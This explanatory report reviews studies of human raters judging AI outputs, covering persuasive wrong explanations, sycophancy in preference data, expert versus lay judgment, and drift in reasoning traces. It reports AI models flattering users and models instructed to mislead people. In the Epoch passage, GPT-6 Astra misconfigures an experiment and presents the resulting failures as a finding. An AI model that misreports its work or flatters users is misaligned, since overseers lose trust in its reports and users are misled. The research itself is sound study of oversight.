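These experiments measured what people believed after a conversation, which is not the same as how they would grade the text. Costello and colleagues come closest to connecting belief with grading, because they also asked participants to rate the arguments. In the first experiment, participants rated arguments for the conspiracy theories 4.11 out of 5 for strength, and arguments against them 3.84. They also said that the arguments for the theories gave them more new information. Yet 26.5% of the claims in those arguments were clearly false, compared with 11.8% in the arguments against. Participants therefore gave higher ratings to the less accurate arguments, though they may have preferred the model that took their side, since they had chosen theories they found partly credible.

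Ordinary rating tasks differ from these experiments in ways that should weaken the effect. Raters usually read an answer without discussing it with the model, and reading alone is less persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a 200-word message moved opinions by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by about 3 points more. Many raters can also look things up, which Liu and colleagues' quiz-takers could not. When raters compare two equally confident answers, confidence gives neither an advantage.

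On the other hand, a rater deciding whether an answer is correct faces nearly the same task as the quiz-takers, who had money at stake and a warning that their partner might mislead them. Raters may not look things up even when they are allowed to, as shown by the crowd workers who missed most of the factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' study. The researchers who ran the quiz told the persuasive models to mislead people. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, but it can still give wrong answers in the same confident style, and training on human ratings could strengthen that style even if nobody intends it.

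### When an explanation lowers accuracy

Persuasive explanations also help raters when the explanations are correct. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, using facts from Wikipedia. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw relevant Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), or both. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants were right when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

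| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

A correct explanation helped participants more than the passages did. A wrong explanation left them less accurate than seeing the claim alone, and much less accurate than reading the passages. Adding the passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy only from 35% to 43%, an increase that could be due to chance. Showing explanations for both sides, a simple form of debate between models, prevented most of the harm from wrong explanations but also removed about half the benefit of correct ones.

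Overall accuracy was almost the same with the explanation (74%) and the passages (73%), but participants took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only 16 people. The later quiz by Liu and colleagues used newer models and found the same pattern of help and harm, although the model's errors were deliberately introduced.

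Whether an explanation improves accuracy overall depends on how often it is right. If it is right with probability p, then

change in accuracy = p × gain when right − (1 − p) × loss when wrong

Explanations lower people's accuracy overall when the share of them that are right is below loss / (gain + loss), where gain is the rise in accuracy from a right explanation and loss is the drop from a wrong one. In Si and colleagues' study, explanations raised accuracy by 26 points over the claim alone when they were right and lowered it by 14 when they were wrong, so they helped overall if more than 35% were right. Compared with the passages, they raised accuracy by only 8 points and lowered it by 19, so more than 70% had to be right. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1, which puts the threshold at 55%. These thresholds assume that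 people would trust the explanations just as much if they were right more or less often.

Current models are right far more often than that on many ordinary questions, so their explanations should usually make readers more accurate. But they can also make raters worse at finding the remaining errors. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and its explanations affect people as ChatGPT's did. Raters who read the explanations would judge about 84% of claims correctly, compared with 78% for raters who read the passages. On the claims the model got wrong, however, they would judge only 35% correctly, compared with 54% for raters who read the passages.

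When participants rejected a wrong explanation without passages to check it against, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false while giving facts that supported it. If newer models contradict themselves less often, raters will more often have to check the facts to find errors.

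## Do raters reward answers that agree with them?

Raters may also accept a wrong answer because it repeats what they, or the person who asked, already believe. Many researchers suspect that language models flatter their users because raters reward agreement and training on those ratings produces more of it. The evidence is fairly weak in large preference datasets and stronger in experiments where people judge advice about their own lives.

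### When agreement counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement or flattery, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count. Identifying it requires judging the user's claim as well as the model's reply.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures whether replies agree with users appropriately, and sorts users' claims into seven kinds to do so. A valid claim is accurate and well supported, an invalid one is false, and a contested one has evidence on both sides. An unverifiable claim concerns the user's own experience, such as "My boss yelled at me today". The other three kinds are partly valid, unsupported and value-based claims. A language model then rates each reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting counts as inappropriate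 agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

A reply can be warm without being sycophantic. In one example, a user's landlord ignored black mould for six months while the user's daughter fell ill, and the user plans to create several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. The sycophantic reply sympathises and doesn't object to the plan. The better reply is just as sympathetic, but it points out that posting from several accounts means writing fake reviews and suggests posting one honest review instead.

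Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use the term social sycophancy for excessive approval of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the reply contradicts the user but still tells them what they wanted to hear. Such cases are harder to identify than sycophancy about facts, because there is usually no gold label for how someone should have treated a friend.

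### The first evidence from preference data

The claim that human ratings encourage sycophancy comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed their answer. All five had been trained partly on human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Wu later used to test choice blindness.

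They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used these comparisons to predict which reply the human rater had preferred. Their formula gave each feature a weight, as style control does for length and formatting.

Leading on a single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, although assertiveness was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful replies. These effects combine, so a reply that led on three features, each enough on its own to give it a 56% chance, would win about 67% of the time. The full formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as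 many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

The result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it appears. GPT-4 labeled which reply agreed better with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" the user had stated. If a user says they are vegetarian, a reply with vegetarian recipes agrees better with their preferences, but it is also the better reply. The analysis controlled for GPT-4's assessment of each reply's truthfulness, but it did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong.

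Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the user was always meant to be wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that brown sugar is healthier than white, and had a model write two replies to each. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers then judged each pair without internet access.

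The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions (those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true). They had not made the mistaken claims themselves, so they had no pride at stake. Their errors seem to come more from being persuaded by arguments they couldn't check than from wanting agreement. But some of the misconceptions are common, and a worker who shared one and rejected its correction would also have been choosing the reply that agreed with them.

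### What changes when the user's claim is checked

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used their own measure to reanalyse HH-RLHF and added two more datasets, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) and Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF crowd workers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. The Chatbot Arena data are users' votes. In Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers graded 41,783 cases in which the user made at least one claim.

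The table shows how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the rejected one. The gap is the first figure minus the third. For Community Alignment, the researchers split each four-way choice into pairs.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
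| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

In all three datasets, the most common outcome was that the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues found for their strongest features. The two studies disagree more about whether this preference is a mistake than about its size.

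To find out, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated the gap separately for different kinds of claim. The table gives some of the results.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
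| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Many of the large gaps are for valid claims, where the more agreeable answer is usually the more accurate one, so raters who preferred it were judging well. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to favor agreement even when the user is wrong.

The +23.4% for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is a clear exception. Voters often preferred the answer that sided more with a user who was in the wrong. The exact figure is uncertain because the category may have had only slightly more than 100 comparisons, the cutoff for reporting. In a category that small, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way if half the pairs were tied. The result is also one of the most extreme among many categories, and such results tend to shrink when researchers repeat the analysis on new data.

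The gaps are much smaller when only clear failures are counted. In Chatbot Arena, inappropriate agreement appeared only in the preferred answer in 10.9% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 8.8%. The gap was also about two percentage points in HH-RLHF, and it was close to zero in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters reacted more strongly to inappropriate pushback, which appeared only in the rejected answer in 6.3% of pairs and only in the preferred answer in 2.2%. The overall preference for agreement may therefore partly reflect a reasonable dislike of being corrected when one is right.

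A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the claims and answers behind all these figures. In a separate check, its grading method matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers. But when two other models regraded the pairs, any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, if either, only 54% to 61% of the time. The gap stayed positive in every dataset with every grader, so its direction is more certain than its size. Random grading errors would make the gap look smaller than it is, because they mix up the more and less agreeable answers. An error that the graders share, such as mistaking a helpful tone for agreement, could make it look larger.

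The gaps are also raw differences that do not account for length or other signs of quality. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually came from different models, and one model may have been both more agreeable and more capable.

### People judging advice about their own lives

In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. For half of them, the model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as justified. These participants rated the responses about 9% higher in quality than the other half did, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

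After using the sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They didn't seem to notice its bias towards them, and described it with words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other participants described theirs. Asking raters whether an answer was impartial may therefore do little to filter out flattery.

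However, the researchers told the version of the model used for comparison to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the participant had done. Some of the 9% may therefore reflect irritation at unfair criticism instead of a liking for flattery.

An experiment with written scenarios avoids some of this problem. The researchers took four disputes from a Reddit forum where most readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They asked 804 people to imagine being the poster and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. Participants again rated the sycophantic reply about 9% higher than the critical one.

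The researchers also varied the style of the replies, making some warm and informal and others more machine-like. Style did not clearly affect whether participants thought they were in the right. But a warm style increased participants' trust in the model's integrity and their willingness to use it again more for critical replies than for sycophantic ones. A warmer tone may therefore recover some of the approval an adviser loses by disagreeing.

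The version published in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment in which 801 people read the same kind of reply and were told that either a person or an AI had written it. The label did not change how much a sycophantic reply convinced them that they were right. Such labels may therefore do little to protect people from flattering advice, even though they strongly affect how people rate creative writing.

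### Accuracy, tone and approval

A balanced assistant can also lose approval without condemning anyone. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas: an objective one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, a default with no special instructions, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. They first tested each persona on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each talked with one persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

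The table shows each persona's final accuracy on the factual questions and how its ratings compared with the objective persona's on a five-point scale, after statistical adjustment.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | baseline | baseline |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

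The most accurate persona was the least popular, but adding sycophancy to the default persona did not make it more popular, perhaps because the default was already very agreeable. On three sets of opinion questions, it sided with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of cases, where 50% would be neutral. Approval may rise with agreement only up to a level that ordinary assistants have already reached. But with about 50 people per persona, the study could easily have missed a difference of a fifth of a point.

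These ratings do not show that people prefer wrong answers. The factual test and the discussions were separate tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answer for participants to reject. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed with participants. An assistant told to point out problems in someone's reasoning may also sound colder, and participants may have disliked only the coldness.

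Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, came closer to isolating the effect of agreement. They gave three assistants the same instructions on tone, format and conversational style, varying only whether the assistant affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Each of 500 participants described a personal situation they wanted advice on, talked briefly with all three assistants without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with.

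A majority of participants (54.6%) chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected from random choice. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In a related experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, but the two did not clearly differ on practical advice or new perspectives.

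This suggests that people like a sycophantic assistant for how the conversation feels, and may not mistake that feeling for better information. A single vote or thumbs-up can't show whether a rater liked the feeling or the information. The participants were also choosing whom to keep talking to, and might have chosen differently if asked which answer was better.

Tone may still explain part of the result despite the identical instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues made the neutral assistant by using a second model call to strip validating language from its replies, which could also have removed ordinary warmth. Novelty is a less likely explanation, because in a three-week study, people who spoke regularly with the sycophantic assistant consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood.

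### Users and third-party annotators

These experiments found a stronger preference for agreement than some of the preference datasets did, likely in part because the participants had a personal stake in the answers. People who are told they treated a friend badly have more reason to resist the reply than a stranger reading it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed only how flattering an answer was, their raters were nearly indifferent, perhaps because the compliments were for someone else.

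The Meta analysis allows a rough test of this idea, because Chatbot Arena voters were real users, while the crowd workers in HH-RLHF were acting as users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked separately at users who seemed defensive or wanted validation. For contested claims from these users, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was almost the same in Chatbot Arena (+18.8%) and HH-RLHF (+19.5%). For unverifiable claims, which concerned the user's own experiences, the gap was +17.2% in Chatbot Arena but only +5.6% in HH-RLHF and −1.4% in Community Alignment. A personal stake may therefore matter most when users make claims about their own experiences.

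Chatbot Arena voters who had made a false claim but invited criticism slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points. People who ask to have an idea tested are probably better judges of the reply than people who want support.

Raters' instructions could also explain some of these differences. Chatbot Arena voters pick the answer they prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment annotators may have thought more explicitly about values, which could have made them warier of one-sided answers. Even so, the project's American annotators favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was false. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers from different models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either instructions or stake.

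In the scenario experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who only imagined being in the wrong favoured the sycophantic reply by 9%, the same as people discussing their own conflicts. This is some evidence against the importance of having a real stake. Asking annotators to put themselves in the user's place, as the HH-RLHF instructions did, may therefore give them some of the user's bias. But the critical replies in the two experiments were very different, so the matching figures could be a coincidence.

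None of these studies had users and strangers rate the same answers, which would measure the effect of personal stake directly. If strangers were less biased, developers would have a reason to rely less on users' votes and thumbs-up clicks. Training on that feedback can make a model flatter users, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update in 2025. But strangers know less about the user's situation, and the crowd workers who read persuasive defences of common misconceptions sometimes believed them even though they had no stake in the answer.

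## How much does expertise help?

Raters who know a subject can catch errors in claims that other people have to take on trust, but irrelevant factors can still sway them. The researchers who voted on SciArena penalised citations that didn't support the text, yet the lawyers in JudgmentBench usually chose the supposedly weaker work when it was longer. Expertise also helps less when nobody can settle a question just by reading the text.

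### Lay readers and medical answers

Most readers can't check what they are told about medicine. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four practising physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

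They then selected 30 answers of each kind and 30 doctors' answers, and showed each of 96 online participants ten at random without saying who had written them. The table gives the average results, with all ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
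| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, only eight percentage points lower than the share for high-accuracy answers. They also rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and the only statistically significant difference between the two was in ease of understanding.

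A HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a tube that drains air from around a collapsed lung. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". A reader without medical knowledge would see nothing obviously wrong with that reply.

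The low-accuracy group included answers that the physicians merely doubted, so the 87% can't be treated as the participants' false positive rate. A "yes" earned three points, a "maybe" two and a "no" one, and answers with nine points or fewer out of 12 went into the low group. An answer with three "maybe" votes and one "yes" would therefore count as low accuracy even though no physician had rejected it.

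The doctors' answers were also a weak basis for comparison. One, about taping an American football player's fingers, was full of misspellings and hard to follow. Shekar and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in length or on a standard readability formula, but such formulas don't measure spelling mistakes.

Knowing who had written an answer seemed to influence the physicians. Three of the original four also rated the doctors' answers, and they scored GPT-3's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same material without knowing the source and found no clear difference on any of these measures. Because the two groups were different people, some of the contrast may come from individual rating habits. General strictness probably doesn't explain it, since a strict rater would mark down both sources.

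The physicians whose accuracy ratings served as gold labels knew that a model had written the answers, which complicates the comparison between lay and expert judgment. Some answers may have been placed in the low group partly for that reason. Physicians who didn't know the source broadly agreed with the lay participants that GPT-3's answers were about as good as the doctors'. The stronger evidence of a weakness in lay judgment is that the participants' ratings differed little between answers that physicians accepted and answers that physicians doubted.

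### Trained writers and general readers

Literary prose has no gold labels, so researchers can compare experts with lay readers but can't say which group is right. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 people from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Each comparison showed two excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a trained writer and one by a model, both imitating the same well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Readers chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style, without knowing who had written either.

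In one version of the test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT for each of 30 authors by training it further on that author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the model's excerpt. The figures for prompted models were calculated from the odds ratios the researchers reported.

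| Model and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% |

The odds ratios can make the preferences look stronger than they were. After fine-tuning, the trained writers chose the model's text on style 74% of the time, so the model won about 2.85 times as often as it lost. The reported odds ratio was 8.16 because it divides the model's odds of winning (0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.85) by the human writer's odds (0.26 / 0.74, or about 0.35).

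With prompting alone, trained writers preferred the human excerpt on quality nearly three times in four, while general readers leaned towards the model's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the model's, though general readers still did so by a wider margin. The model's share of choices rose by about 31 percentage points among trained writers and about 13 among general readers.

The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08 for the quality of prompted excerpts. The 57% in the table is therefore a slight average preference among people with very different tastes.

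After fine-tuning, the trained writers' kappa for quality rose to 0.67, even though their choices were split more evenly between the model and the human writers. They must have agreed about particular pairs, because a shared preference for one kind of author could not have produced that much agreement with such an even split. The agreement may still reflect tastes they picked up in similar programmes.

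The trained writers may also have recognised the prompted models' prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose prompted excerpts with higher Pangram scores, but general readers were not. Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16% of this link.

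The other 84% could reflect faults that the researchers didn't measure, or a dislike of anything that sounded like a model. The trained writers had some reason for such a dislike, because they had written the human excerpts, although none of them judged their own. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that an expert verdict on a model's writing may not hold after the model is trained further. The excerpts were only about a page long, which is too short to test whether a model could sustain a plot.

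### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Judging a research proposal requires predicting what will happen when someone tries it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such predictions in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having researchers carry out the ideas. In an earlier study by the same team, experts in natural language processing scored proposals by other experts and by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They rated the agent's ideas as more novel and, on average, as more exciting and more likely to work.

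For the follow-up, the team randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on experiments and each wrote a short paper. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the agent. A new group of 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
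|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance. The change in each idea's score is better evidence, because it removes much of the variation between strong and weak ideas. Effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points for the agent's ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

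The first reviewers' mistake is also clearest on effectiveness. They were predicting how well each method would work, while the later reviewers could see the results. On average, the predictions were about right for human ideas and much too high for the agent's. Even for human ideas, the reviewers didn't predict individual proposals well. In most cases, scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated. The agent's proposals that had seemed most exciting tended to produce less exciting papers.

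Researchers spent an average of 94 hours on the agent's ideas and 113 on the human ones, so poorer execution is a possible explanation. But reviewers gave the two sets of projects the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for faithfulness to the idea. The researchers working on the agent's ideas also reported slightly more familiarity with their topics.

A more likely explanation is that a proposal can sound promising without addressing the practical problems of a real project. The later reviewers considered more factors and found weaknesses that the first reviewers had missed. The first reviewers had the expertise to assess the work but lacked the evidence, which took about 4,400 hours to produce. The agent relied on a model from 2024, so ratings of current models' ideas may fall less, but a reviewer who reads only the proposal still has to guess how the project would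 turn out.

### Specialists grading finished work

Experts are better placed when they grade finished work of a kind they do themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, has been testing whether models can do its staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt at each task and no human help.

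Epoch scored AI models' work by the share of items it met on a rubric for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person. The models may also have met mostly the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

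In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who runs such experiments would suspect the settings, but a reader who didn't know how they work could easily have taken this for a discovery.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on a round with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so they would have been poor substitutes for the human graders.

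The hand grading ranked the models differently from Epoch's own benchmark index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% from the graders and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were level on the index, as Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In October, GPT-6 Astra had led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but the graders scored them equally.

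Benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to mark, while Epoch's rubrics also cover matters of judgment, such as whether a chart communicates its point. This explanation fits Mowshowitz's impression that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. The small number of tasks may also have contributed. If 11 tasks count equally, each is worth about nine points of the average, so completely failing two more would be enough to open a gap of 17 or 18 points.

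Epoch's staff can judge well whether work is acceptable at Epoch, but another employer might have different requirements. Epoch's choice of tasks also makes complete failure more likely. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion with older models. Its benchmark covers 44 occupations and draws its tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work. The two results are compatible, because a model can come close to an expert's overall standard and still miss items that an employer insists on. The occupations and tasks also differ, so the contrast doesn't show that Epoch's graders were stricter.

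### Hard to find but easy to check

A rater may be able to check work they couldn't produce. In mathematics, for example, many people can confirm some results that almost nobody could have found. The reviewers of research ideas had the opposite problem, because they could have written proposals of their own but couldn't tell by reading whether someone else's would work.

A recent example concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about maps, or rules that turn one list of numbers into another. The rules here are polynomials, meaning formulas built from addition and multiplication. For example, the map

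F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

turns (1, 2) into (5, 2). It can be undone by another polynomial map, which turns (u, v) back into (u − v², v).

The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, describes how the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map can undo the original.

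In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using Claude Fable 5. His post on X, quoted in the title of Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, was very casual, but readers didn't need to rely on its presentation or on his reputation to judge the claim.

To check this counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a reader calculates the map's Jacobian determinant, confirms that it is a non-zero constant, and then confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. No map can undo that, because it would have to send one point back to two. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short computer code that verifies the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian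 Conjecture*, verified it in Isabelle, a program for checking proofs, and note that other verifications appeared on the day of the announcement.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao observed that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample is a map made of three polynomials, one of which contains (1 + xy)³z. Expanding this gives a term of degree seven, x³y³z. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three of them have 360. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

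### Proofs that are hard to check

A long proof usually offers no such shortcut, because a reader has to confirm each step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

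A sign error is easy to miss because a line looks almost the same with a plus as with a minus. If a proof has 300 lines and one wrong sign, a reader who carefully checks 30 lines at random has a 10% chance of checking the faulty one. The reader's overall impression of the proof won't help much, since the other 299 lines may be excellent.

Errors can also spread between papers, because mathematicians routinely build on earlier results without proving them again. A specialist who checks only a paper's new steps could find them all correct and still accept a false conclusion because the mistake is in a paper it cites.

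OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the collection, but that isn't an estimate of the share with serious errors, because specialists couldn't read everything in one day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more.

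The number of manuscripts is a problem even for readers who could check any one of them. If each took a specialist 20 hours, reading all 722 would take roughly seven years of full-time work. Many would need a specialist in a particular branch of mathematics, so the work would fall on a few people. Machine-checked proofs can greatly reduce how much they have to check.

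## Can people judge reasoning text that was not written for readers?

Unlike a mathematical proof, the reasoning trace a model generates before its final answer may not be written for anyone to read. Someone who reads a trace to look for mistakes or to learn how the model reached its answer has to follow the text, find errors in it, and tell which parts affected the answer. These are separate abilities, and a reader may be able to follow a trace without being able to do the other two.

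### Why traces drift from ordinary prose

Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The expected reward on a question is then

expected reward = Σ P(trace) × P(correct answer | trace)

where the sum covers every trace the model might write, and the second factor is the chance of a correct answer after that trace. The wording of a trace matters only through that chance. If a clear trace and a garbled one both lead to the right answer 90% of the time, they are worth the same, so the reward gives the model no reason to favour the clear one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, does constrain the wording, because it penalises the model for giving low probability to the words in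 the examples.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, made this argument precise. They measured drift by how unlikely a model is to produce the text that people would write, and proved that drift is bounded under supervised fine-tuning but not under RLVR.

The proof shows only that drift can happen. Sullivan and Koller suspect that it happens when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems, because new habits of wording can develop along with it. They trained three small models on grade-school maths with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, then had other small models guess a trace's final answer from its opening part. Two of the trained models could solve very few of the problems beforehand, and their RLVR traces were harder to follow than their supervised fine-tuning traces. The third could already solve many of the problems,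 and its two kinds of trace were about equally easy to follow. This fits the hypothesis, but three models with no more than 1.5 billion parameters are weak evidence for a general rule.

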